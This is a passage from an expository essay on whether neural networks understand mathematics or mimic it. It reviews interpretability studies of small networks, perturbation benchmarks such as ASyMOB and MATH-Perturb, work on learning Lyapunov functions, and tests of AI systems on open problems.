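The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the correct answer scores highest. With only one circle, neighboring answers would score almost the same. For 55 + 71, the correct answer, 13, would score 1 and the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 moves a point 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places around instead of one. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 14 would score about −2.

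Nanda and colleagues first noticed wave-like patterns in the weights, then confirmed the algorithm by intervening on the network. Ten combinations of neuron outputs carry the sines and cosines for the five circles. Deleting the rest of the neuron outputs halved the network's error, and deleting only those ten made it do worse than random guessing.

They also followed the algorithm as it formed. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the examples. Over the next 8,000 passes, its answers to the training problems relied increasingly on the circles, but its accuracy on new problems stayed low until the memorized answers faded. Someone who tested the network only on new problems after 5,000 passes would have concluded that it had just memorized the examples, although the general method was already forming. The networks switched to the general method only when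 trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favors compact solutions, or some similar pressure.

Other networks have reached similar solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures used trigonometric identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes a common account, notes that in earlier work, changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. A mechanism found in one network may therefore be absent from another that gives equally good answers.

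Failing to find an algorithm is also weak evidence that there is none. For multiplication modulo a prime, earlier researchers looked for waves and found a clutter of every frequency, so the method seemed different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the clutter came from the analysis, and that the network turns multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged in this order, the analysis finds the same kind of clean pattern as for addition.

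Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar case involving the board game Othello. A transformer that had seen only lists of moves, never a board, learned to produce legal moves. Simple probes failed to read the position from its activity when researchers labelled the discs black and white, but succeeded almost perfectly when they labelled them "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. When researchers altered the network's record of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so the record was part of how it chose its moves.

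### A rule with one case missing

Gray (2026) also tested the internals of small transformers that learned a parity rule with one of its eight cases withheld. In the successful networks, the first layer mostly gathered the neighboring cells and the second computed the result. A probe could read the correct next value with 98.4 percent accuracy after the second layer, but only at chance before it. Deleting the first layer's contribution cut accuracy by 79 to 87 percent, and deleting the second's removed it entirely.

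Gray also fitted a formula to two of these networks. For three cells L, C and R, each 0 or 1, the parity rule is

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR

The fitted formulas had large coefficients on the products, so the networks did more than add up evidence from each cell. The perfect fit proves little by itself, since a formula with eight coefficients can match any rule with eight cases. Gray claims only that the networks compute parity and accepts that different circuits could do so.

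A second experiment comes closer to combining rules of calculus. Gray trained a transformer on chains of two whole-number operations, chosen from seven such as bitwise AND and OR. The network had to work out from an example which two operations produced the result, then apply them to a new number. Gray withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations. The network beat the standard similarity-based methods on withheld pairs, and its accuracy roughly halved when it could not write down the intermediate result. When Gray changed the numbers to fit a different second operation, the network named the new operation correctly in 77 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the operation.

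The network had been trained on each operation in other pairs, so it was combining familiar operations in a new way. The integration network often failed to do this when integrating a sum of functions that it could integrate separately. The two results are compatible because Gray's shows what a transformer can learn under favorable training, while the other describes one particular transformer.

### A bag of heuristics

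General language models seem to add and subtract in a less orderly way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", a large number of neurons that each respond to a narrow numerical pattern and raise the probability of answers that fit it. For example, a neuron in layer 30 of one model responds when the result is between 4 and 6. The numbers it promotes most strongly are 5, 005 and 05, but 948 and 891 are also among its top ten.

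No single neuron of this kind could add two numbers, but many together can. For 37 + 48, some neurons might favor answers in the eighties and others answers ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies both, so the network gets the right answer without any part of it carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

This is perhaps the closest known counterpart to Davis's student, and it also shows why his comparison is ambiguous. A student with only a few rough hunches would do poorly, but enough hunches that overlap correctly can give the right answer to almost every problem of a familiar size, though they aren't guaranteed to work beyond that size.

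So there are more than two possible answers to whether a network understands mathematics or mimics it. Nanda's network has an algorithm that covers every case of its problem. Charton's networks have rules that are exact but cover only some cases, and the language models combine many heuristics to produce an answer. None of these is a lookup table, but only Nanda's network has the general method that "having the rule" suggests.

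### Networks closer to integration

The network most similar to the Lample–Charton model that anyone has analyzed at the level of circuits performs symbolic regression and also writes its formulas in prefix notation. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Van Breda and Acar (2026) isolated 28 circuits in this network, each a small set of components that is enough to produce a particular symbol.

Van Breda and Acar tested a 57-component circuit for writing "sin" by replacing the activity of every other component with its average. The network still ranked "sin" first in 70 percent of the cases where it was correct, compared with 73 percent for the intact network. When they replaced the 57 components instead, "sin" was never among the top three choices. For the logarithm, a 50-component circuit was right 66 percent of the time and the intact network only 31 percent, presumably because some of the other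 components made the wrong symbol rank higher.

These experiments locate the components that matter but don't explain what those components calculate, so they don't show whether the network recognizes a sine curve by a general method or by a collection of cues. Van Breda and Acar also tried probes and a form of attribution on the same network, found that both mostly picked up correlations, and advise against using either to identify causes.

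A study of a differential equation came closer to identifying a method. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) examined transformers that predict the motion of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Without friction, the equation is y″ + ω²y = 0, where ω sets the speed of the oscillation. One way to find the position after a time t, starting from position y₀ and velocity v₀, is the exact formula

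y = y₀·cos(ωt) + (v₀/ω)·sin(ωt)

Another method is the approximation y₀ + v₀t − ½ω²y₀t², which is accurate only for short times. Each method has its own intermediate quantities, so the researchers used probes to look for them in the networks. They concluded that the transformers use the matrix exponential, a known technique that is equivalent to the exact formula in this case. The networks predict numbers rather than a formula for y, so the result concerns numerical solution, not the symbolic solution that Lample and Charton studied.

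For integration itself, the available evidence comes from networks that choose a method. In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) used 1.5 million examples to train a separate transformer for each of several Maple routines, to predict whether the routine would succeed on a given function. The transformers were 93 to 99 percent accurate on 60,000 test problems. For the Trager routine, the transformer was right 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for Maple's own check.

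Barket and colleagues then used an attribution method that moves the input gradually from a blank starting point to the real problem and adds up each symbol's effect on the prediction. For the Risch routine, the absolute value symbol always counted against success, usually heavily. People who already knew the theory explained this by noting that nobody has proved that the Risch algorithm works on functions containing absolute values. The network could have learned the connection without that theory, since its labels recorded only whether the routine had succeeded. The finding still suggested a simple improvement to Maple's own check.

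In other cases a network performs well and nobody knows how. Charton has trained transformers on the coefficients of formulas that describe collisions between subatomic particles. In the slides for *Transformers for maths and physics*, he reports that one network, given 66 coefficients of the previous, simpler formula, predicted a coefficient of the next one with 98.1 percent accuracy. He writes that a function connecting them to it "certainly exists (but we have no idea what it is)". The network still learned when the 66 numbers were shuffled, which is a clue to the function but doesn't identify it.

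### What the integration network might contain

The Lample–Charton model may also use different mechanisms for different parts of an answer. It never failed on logarithms, which only require copying coefficients, but often failed where it had to divide them. Transformers can learn a general copying procedure. Beckmann and Queloz describe a circuit called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and repeats whatever followed it. It works even on random sequences, so it doesn't depend on having seen the particular symbols together before. A similar circuit in the integration network would explain its perfect score on logarithms, but nobody has looked for one.

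Lample and Charton released their network, so researchers can use the techniques that worked on other networks to test how it computes coefficients. The network integrates 30·cos(39x) correctly and 17·cos(83x) incorrectly. A researcher could run both problems, copy the activity of one component at a time from the first run into the second, and record which copies change the coefficient in the answer. Repeating this for many pairs of coefficients would show whether the same few components always set the coefficient, as we'd expect of a partly learned division procedure, or whether different components set it for different numbers, as we'd expect of a bag of heuristics.

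## Perturbation tests on general language models

A general language model learns from textbooks, web pages and code, so nobody can list the integrals it was trained on. Unlike the Lample–Charton model, it can also write out its working before it answers. Researchers test such models much as Welleck and colleagues tested the integration network, by altering problems without changing the solution method.

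Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) built *ASyMOB*, a large test of this kind for university-level mathematics, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML. They began with 100 "seed" problems: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions, a large family of special functions. They took 55 from existing collections and mathematics olympiads and wrote the other 45. From the seeds they produced a set of 35,368 problems.

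### How ASyMOB changes a problem

One seed asks for the integral of

(x − 1)·eˣ / (x·(x + eˣ))

The substitution u = eˣ/x solves it, because the function equals u′/(1 + u), and the antiderivative is log(1 + eˣ/x). (The seed is a definite integral, so the solver also has to subtract the values at two endpoints.) Shalyt and colleagues then add four symbols:

A·(Fx − 1)·e^(Fx) / (Fx·(B·e^(Fx) + FGx))

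The substitution u = e^(Fx)/(Fx) still works and gives the antiderivative (A/(BF))·log(G + B·e^(Fx)/(Fx)), but the solver has to keep track of four constants. Shalyt and colleagues allowed only changes of this sort. For example, they would change x²·eˣ to x²·e^(Fx), but not to x^(2B)·eˣ, whose integral needs a special function.

They added two to five symbols to each seed by hand, and a program made the other variants. It removed symbols in every possible combination. It replaced them with whole numbers of up to ten digits. It also replaced them with expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax), the identity in Davis's example. A harder expression of this kind is

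sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1))) / (Ax)

which equals 1 because the logarithm is the inverse hyperbolic sine of Ax. The models could simplify each of these expressions when it came by itself.

Each model had one attempt per problem, so no checker picked the right answer out of 50 candidates. SymPy compared each answer with the reference, symbolically and at five random points. Shalyt and colleagues dropped the answers that their software could not translate or check, roughly 6 percent of those it extracted. This may inflate the scores of models that often write broken formulas.

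### Scores on seeds and variants

They tested 13 models, five of them both with and without the ability to run code. The average score fell from 74.6 percent on the seeds to 46.8 percent on the whole set. These are the percentages solved by six of the models without code, and by SymPy:

| Solver | Seeds | Added symbols | Added numbers | Expressions equal to 1 | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
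| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

More than half of the 35,368 problems contain expressions equal to 1, so they strongly affect the results in the last column. Another 10,000 are seeds with random two- or three-digit numbers, and these seeds count only in the last column.

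The three best models are about 20 points ahead of the next best. The differences among those three are not meaningful, because models tend to get variants of the same seed question right or wrong together. Shalyt and colleagues estimate that the whole set carries about as much information as 1,440 independent questions.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are useful to compare because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, with rewards for right answers reached after long written working. R1 scores about 15 points higher than V3 on problems with added symbols and about 41 points higher on problems with expressions equal to 1. The latter require several simplifications before the underlying problem can be solved, so we would expect written working to help most there.

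Integrals were the hardest of the five topics, with an average of 42.6 percent compared with 59.5 percent for limits. The three best models solved 70 to 72 percent of the integral variants and 74 to 80 percent of the differential equations.

Anyone who can solve a problem with letters in it can solve it with numbers, by working with letters and substituting at the end. Yet 12 of the 18 combinations of model and code setting scored lower with numbers than with symbols, which is hard to reconcile with the models using a general rule. The comparison is rough, since some of the numbers had ten digits and left more room for copying errors.

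When the program replaced every added symbol with 1, it produced the original problem with a few superfluous 1s, which a student would cross out. The 1s lengthened some formulas by only 3 or 4 percent, but scores still fell, in some cases by half or more.

### A program that works by rule also fails

Shalyt and colleagues take the falling scores as a sign that models rely on memorized patterns. They argue that a model that has learned the rule should do equally well whether a constant is 1 or A, so one whose score collapses must have been imitating.

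SymPy is a counterexample in the paper's table. It works entirely by programmed rules, yet its score fell from 100 to 39.2 percent. Only two of the 13 models, GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma 3n, kept a smaller share of their seed score. SymPy's rules are valid, but it fails when it can't find a sequence of them that solves the problem. Extra symbols make the intermediate formulas longer, and its simplifier misses some identities. It could not reduce two of the five harder expressions to 1, though models solved many problems containing them.

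The size of SymPy's drop is partly an artefact of how the seeds were chosen. Shalyt and colleagues validated the seeds with computer algebra, so they kept only problems that such systems could solve. SymPy therefore started at 100 percent, and any change could only lower its score, while the models were not guaranteed a perfect start. But the argument against the usual reading requires only that a solver with correct rules often fails on variants of seeds it has solved, and SymPy failed on about four in ten of the problems with added symbols.

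A drop in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the change to the problem added work. A capable solver may fail on the inserted identities because they take a lot of work to simplify. Failure is much better evidence that a solver depends on the problem's appearance when the change adds no work, as with the superfluous 1s. SymPy removes a multiplication by 1 as it reads a formula, so that variant would be identical to the seed for it, but several language models scored lower on it.

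### Putting the seed and its answer in the prompt

Some seeds may have been in the models' training data, since more than half came from published collections. To test how much this could matter, Shalyt and colleagues put the seed and its answer in the prompt before the variant. They tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Nvidia's Nemotron Super.

On the variants with superfluous 1s, whose answer the model could now see, scores rose by 2, 27 and 43.5 percent respectively. On harder variants, with three-digit numbers or three added symbols, they rose by only 2, 5.1 and 6.8 percent. Shalyt and colleagues conclude that having seen a seed cannot explain much of a model's success on the harder variants.

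This is good evidence that these models don't copy as Davis's student would, by taking the known answer and adjusting its constants, since they gained little from seeing the answer alone. But a model that had memorized a full worked solution might gain more, and a model trained on thousands of problems altered in the same way certainly could. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and regard it as a benefit, since a model that improved on freshly generated variants would have learned something general. But such a model might not have learned anything general. The integration network also did well on freshly generated problems, as long as they came from a familiar generator.

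### What code tools add

Five of the models could write and run Python, which gave them access to SymPy. GPT-4o gained the most, rising from 40 to 76 percent on the seeds and from 16.8 to 35.3 percent on the whole set. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 54.9 to 58.1 percent. The stronger models did no better with code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 78.5 to 69.5 percent.

SymPy alone solves 39 percent of the problems, which explains much of this. It greatly helps a model that solves 17 percent but adds little to one that solves 78 percent. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a plain call to SymPy also fails on most of the problems the best models miss.

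They give one example of an integral that GPT-4o got wrong by itself and the computer algebra systems could not solve. But when the prompt told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution and then use a computer algebra system, Mathematica solved the simplified version. This division of labour, with the model supplying the substitution and Mathematica doing the exact algebra, is similar to AlphaIntegrator's.

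Tools can also reduce accuracy. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes an agent that split each problem into parts, solved them, and checked the solutions with SymPy before combining them. On 20 symbolic problems, the agent solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while a language model on its own solved all 20 every time. The agent's score depended mainly on how well the language model split the problem. SymPy did catch some mistakes, such as a wrong discriminant, which the agent then corrected. The test was small, and it could not have shown an improvement in accuracy because the language model already solved every problem on its own.

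### Irrelevant numbers in word problems

The best-known claim that small changes expose a lack of reasoning comes from tests on school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, and found that models' scores varied and tended to fall. When they added a clause containing a number irrelevant to the answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent, and the largest drop for any model was about 65 percent. They attributed such results to the models' inability to do "genuine logical reasoning".

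Researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus write such clauses for about 1,000 problems, and the original drop reappeared. They then had an OpenAI model judge whether each clause was irrelevant. A remark that a worker took unpaid leave in an earlier month cannot affect a total for later months, but a remark that an item was on sale for €12 last month leaves doubt about which price to use. Only 117 of 945 clauses passed. On those problems each model lost at most two points, which could be due to chance.

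The improvement came from the questions, not a better model, since the retest used the same 2024 version of GPT-4o that had done badly in Apple's experiment. Many of the models' "errors" came from using a number that a careful reader might also have used, assuming it was mentioned for a reason.

The retest used language models to sort the clauses, and they may have kept the ones that language models can easily ignore. A second model kept 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12, and the result was the same, but the two models' judgments often differed. Human judges would provide a better test. Even so, the original drop no longer supports the conclusion that the models cannot reason.

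Shalyt and colleagues write that their results extend the 2024 finding to symbolic mathematics. The ambiguity does not apply here, since sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax) equals 1 regardless of intent. But their claim about reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, where they credit the three best models with strong generalization.

### When the old method stops working

Having a rule also means not using it where it doesn't apply. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students made two versions of each problem with similarly small changes to the wording, one that the original method could still solve and one that it could not.

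For example, an original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random, and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit consecutively, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens in a third of the consecutive arrangements, so the answer is 1/36.

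The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the 18 models solved:

| Model | Original | Same method | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

All 18 models did worse on problems altered so that the original method no longer worked. As with SymPy, the drop proves little by itself, because Huang and colleagues designed these problems to need harder mathematics. The wrong answers are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered seating problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and in three of the ten failures it reduced the new condition to the old one and followed the original reasoning. Another problem originally asked for every whole number that satisfies an equation, and the altered version asked for only the smallest. In 5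 of 20 attempts, o1-mini did the harder mathematics correctly but gave both solutions to the altered equation, 10 and 13, instead of only 10.

After reading samples of 20 wrong answers, Huang and colleagues estimate that errors of this kind make up 40 percent of o1-mini's failures and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The samples are small, but they include a recognizable kind of error, in which the models had learned a method well enough to apply it to new numbers but didn't notice that the problem called for a different one. The models get further than Davis's student, and students who do know the rules often make the same mistake.

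Huang and colleagues also put the original problem in the prompt, this time with a full worked solution. Nearly all the models then did better on problems that the same method solves. On problems that needed a different method, the example helped the large models correct 24 to 40 percent of their earlier errors, but it also caused new errors, equal in number to 18 to 40 percent of the earlier ones. Most models gained less than five points overall.

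### Results on newer models

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the problem collections no longer distinguish between the best systems. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), which uses 500 problems from MATH, with a score of 96.4 percent. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were less than half a point behind. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models.

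Results on integrals with unfamiliar coefficients have improved greatly since 2021. The integration network often failed when Welleck and colleagues gave it unusual coefficients. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, generated 1,000 integrals with random coefficients from many classes of function and tested seven open models on them, all small by current standards. The models solved 98.3 percent on average, and the smallest, Qwen3 4B Thinking, solved 99.9 percent. The two sets of problems differ, but both test whether a solver can apply a routine method to unfamiliar numbers.

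Li and colleagues also put several problems in one prompt. With six integrals at a time, the average score fell by 2.5 points. The weakest model, a version of Llama with eight billion weights, fell from 93.7 to 86.7 percent, and it wrote about 613 tokens (words or pieces of words) per integral instead of 2,462. Across models and subjects, answers contained less working per problem as the number of problems in a prompt increased, and accuracy fell most on the problems that needed the longest working. Even Claude Opus 5, a leading model of 2026, lost about seven points on graduate-level science questions when answering ten at once, although it had answered each of them correctly in all three earlier attempts.

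This result reflects too little effort on each question, not a loss of scientific knowledge. It complicates every perturbation test, because a model may fail on a variant that is longer or needs more steps for the same reason. Failures on ASyMOB's variants with inserted identities are particularly open to this explanation.

Tests on harder integrals show progress more clearly than robustness. The qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee had 20 problems, and most human entrants solve three to six. According to *LADDER*, GPT-4o scored 42 percent and OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning at length, scored 80 percent. A model with only seven billion weights rose from 50 to 73 percent after LADDER's training. On the definite integrals of *IntegralBench* (2025), the best of nine models solved 56 percent when it had to give an exact formula.

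The ASyMOB group has since tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, on about 1,500 hard integrals. In *Generate, Verify, Refine*, Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose an answer, which a computer algebra system checks by differentiation and at numerical points. If the check fails, the model is told that its answer has the wrong derivative and tries again. They illustrate this with the integral of x⁷·cos(x⁴). A first attempt gives ¼x⁴·sin(x⁴), whose derivative contains an unwanted x³·sin(x⁴). Adding ¼cos(x⁴) to the answer cancels that term. The Lample–Charton system had no way to correct an answer like this.

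A model can also propose a rewritten problem, which the algebra system checks before anyone relies on it. One integral, x³·log³(x + 2)·log(x + 3), defeated both the algebra system and the language model. The model then suggested writing x³ in powers of x + 2, as

(x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8

and solved the result. Belyy and colleagues found that the strongest models did well on the first attempt, and that feedback and rewriting still added solved integrals. The gains from rewriting were larger for models that reason less well.

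The success rate on the 1,500 integrals does not show whether the newer models still lose points when a familiar problem changes. The set mixes ASyMOB problems with contest questions and several other collections, so the overall rate cannot show the gap between seeds and variants. Piotrowski and Yang's *AntiderivBench* is better suited to this question because it pairs MIT Integration Bee problems with harder versions made by symbolic manipulation, but the harder versions have the same drawback as those in MATH-Perturb.

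Nobody seems to have published ASyMOB scores by type of change for the leading models of 2026, or rerun MATH-Perturb on them. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since Shalyt and colleagues spent $799 to run all 35,368 ASyMOB problems on o4-mini without code. At that rate, the 100 variants with superfluous 1s, which require nothing new from a solver, would cost a little over $2.

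## Problems that nobody had solved before

When a network solves an open problem, it can't have used the simplest kind of mimicry, looking up a stored answer, because nobody had written the answer down. But Davis's student had never seen the exam questions either, and could sometimes produce a correct new answer from a feeling for what answers look like. So a new solution is strong evidence against mimicry only if a feeling for answers could not have produced it.

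### Stability and Lyapunov functions

Soon after the work on integrals, Charton, Hayat and Lample (2020), in *Learning advanced mathematical computations from examples*, trained transformers to judge whether systems of differential equations are stable. Such a system describes how several quantities change together. At an equilibrium none of them changes, and the equilibrium is locally stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. For example, x′ = x² − x has an equilibrium at 0. Near 0, x² is tiny compared with x, so x′ is close to −x and a small disturbance dies away. If a disturbance pushes x above 1, x grows without limit.

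With several quantities, the textbook method differentiates every equation with respect to every quantity, arranges the results in a matrix and calculates its eigenvalues, which may be complex. The equilibrium is locally stable if all their real parts are negative and unstable if any is positive. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the method is inconclusive.

The researchers trained a transformer on tens of millions of random systems, each labeled only as stable or not, as calculated by mathematical software. On new systems, half of them stable, it was right 96.4 percent of the time. A text classifier that looked only at which symbols and short runs of symbols occurred was right 60.6 percent of the time, so stability isn't easy to guess from a formula's appearance. A transformer trained on systems of two to five equations was right on 78.7 percent of systems with six.

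These problems have a known method, but the network doesn't seem to follow it. Giving it the matrix of derivatives during training, which would help a person, did not raise its accuracy. Charton and colleagues conclude that their networks "most probably" learned shortcuts, much as people can speak a language without knowing its rules. They looked for the shortcuts in the attention patterns and found nothing they could interpret.

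In another task, the network had to supply a feedback matrix, a set of numbers for steering a system so that it stays near its equilibrium. 15.8 percent of its answers came within 10 percent of the stored matrix, but 66.5 percent would have worked. The researchers took this as a sign that the network might have learned the property that makes such a matrix work. Another possible explanation is that many matrices close to the stored one also work, so a rough imitation often succeeds.

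Eigenvalues say nothing about large disturbances. For those, mathematicians use a result that Lyapunov proved in 1892. An equilibrium is stable if there is a function V, now called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, unlimited far away, and never increasing as the system evolves. The energy of a weight on a spring with friction is one example. Another comes from the system

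x′ = −y − x³

y′ = x − y³

The eigenvalue method gives no verdict here, because both real parts are zero. But take V = x² + y², the squared distance from the equilibrium. Its rate of change is

V′ = 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = 2x(−y − x³) + 2y(x − y³) = −2x⁴ − 2y⁴

This is never positive, so the system never moves further from the equilibrium.

Checking V took one line, but nobody knows a general method for finding it. Programs can find it only for some small systems built from polynomials. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers to guess V, using problems generated backward from the answers. Setting x′ and y′ to minus the derivatives of V would have reduced the task to integration, so their generator multiplies those derivatives by random nonnegative quantities, then adds terms with no net effect on V. For V = x² + y², minus the derivatives are −2x and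 −2y. Multiplying them by x²/2 and y²/2 gives −x³ and −y³. Adding −y to the first and x to the second, whose effects on V cancel, gives the system above.

They also tried to remove clues to the answer. An obvious way to build the added terms would have left a factor calculated from V's derivatives in the problem, and the network could have worked back from it. Davis had worried about similar clues in the order of an integral's factors.

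The table shows the percentage of systems for which each method found a Lyapunov function. The transformers had 50 guesses per system, and separate programs checked the guesses.

| Systems | Transformer | Best other neural tool | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| New polynomial systems from the training generator | 99 | 24 | 15 |
| Small systems that the conventional solver can solve | 84 | 46 | 100, by construction |
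| Random polynomial systems, up to 5 equations | 10.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Random systems with other functions | 12.7 | 3.5 | cannot attempt them |

The comparison with the other neural tools favors the transformer, because those tools were designed for a more local version of the problem. Alfarano and colleagues also gave 25 first-year master's students three systems each from the second group. The students had half an hour and solved 9.3 percent. Scores on random systems are low partly because many such systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

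The last row is the best evidence of something new. It represents about 2,500 solved systems of a kind for which no algorithm is known, although the checking programs guaranteed some of these answers only within a chosen region around the equilibrium. These networks also depended less on how their training problems were generated than the integration network did. Versions trained only on backward problems solved 73 to 75 percent of solvable systems generated forward, compared with 27.5 percent in the corresponding test for integrals.

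Much of this success could still come from a feeling for answers like that of Davis's student. The network was trained on a million systems with their Lyapunov functions, and it needed only one correct guess in 50. Alfarano and colleagues suggest that it may have a kind of "super-intuition", without claiming that it reasons. This is close to the student's feeling, but they attribute it to a deep understanding of the problem.

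### How a test can rule out prior exposure

A general language model is trained on much of the mathematical literature, so a solution that looks new may come from a forgotten paper. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test designed to avoid this. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems that Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that he considered both important and difficult. All were open in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned a solution from it. When solutions enter the training data of later models, Epoch AI can drop those problems and compare the models on the rest.

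Open problems have no known solutions to check against, so the models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

Writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it, so these scores may understate the models' mathematical ability. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

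Another approach uses problems that someone has solved but not published. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Nature*) describes one such test, First Proof, for which ten mathematicians each supplied a problem. The best of four systems solved six of them, though stronger models have appeared since the test in June.

Several systems solved one of the problems by adapting the solution of a similar problem from an earlier paper. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, said that some of them copied phrases from that paper line by line without citing it. She also thought that the problems no system solved tended to be further from the published literature. Training data can contain the methods for solving a problem even when it doesn't contain the answer, and these systems relied heavily on such methods.

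### Fifty calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors made their problems by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers, so the collection is partly a research-level perturbation test.

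One problem concerns a black string, a relative of the black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper treats a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to adapt the equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3, both with web access, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. We'd expect this mistake from a solver that imitates the most similar example.

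GPT-6 Astra solved this problem and 48 others, at an average cost of under $3. Without web search it solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature, so it had evidently memorized a good deal of physics. Two of its extra failures were problems it wrongly rejected as impossible. The Lample–Charton model could not reject a problem even when it was impossible.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the contributors, they found that the reference solutions were wrong and Astra was right every time. These answers are better evidence than the score. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so leakage is possible, but a correct answer that contradicts the answer key can't have been copied from it.

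The one problem that no model solved asked for a differential equation that produces a given curve. Its contributor had started from the equation and so knew something that the solver had to reconstruct. Whoever makes an integral by backward generation has the same advantage. The problem also depended on loosely used terms, so the failure is little evidence about the models' ability in physics.

### The invariant subspace problem

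In December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to a much more famous problem. A linear transformation is a rule that moves vectors around while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation keeps some line in place, only stretching or turning the vectors on it. Such a line is an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the natural generalization of ordinary space, keeps in place some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space.

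The answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces is no. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Claude model found a counterexample on 14 November, and the paper that proves it is five pages long. Anthropic also released a Lean proof. A person has to check that the Lean statement expresses what mathematicians meant by the question, because no program can. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026) reports that the Lean proof passed three separate checkers and that its statement matches the Hilbert-space problem.

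The answer can't have been in the training data. Nor was the literature pointing toward it, since two preprints from 2023 had claimed to prove the opposite. But the model did have help. On 5 November it read a construction from an OpenAI result on a weaker problem, about subspaces that stay in place under every transformation that commutes with T. (Two transformations commute if the order in which we apply them makes no difference.)

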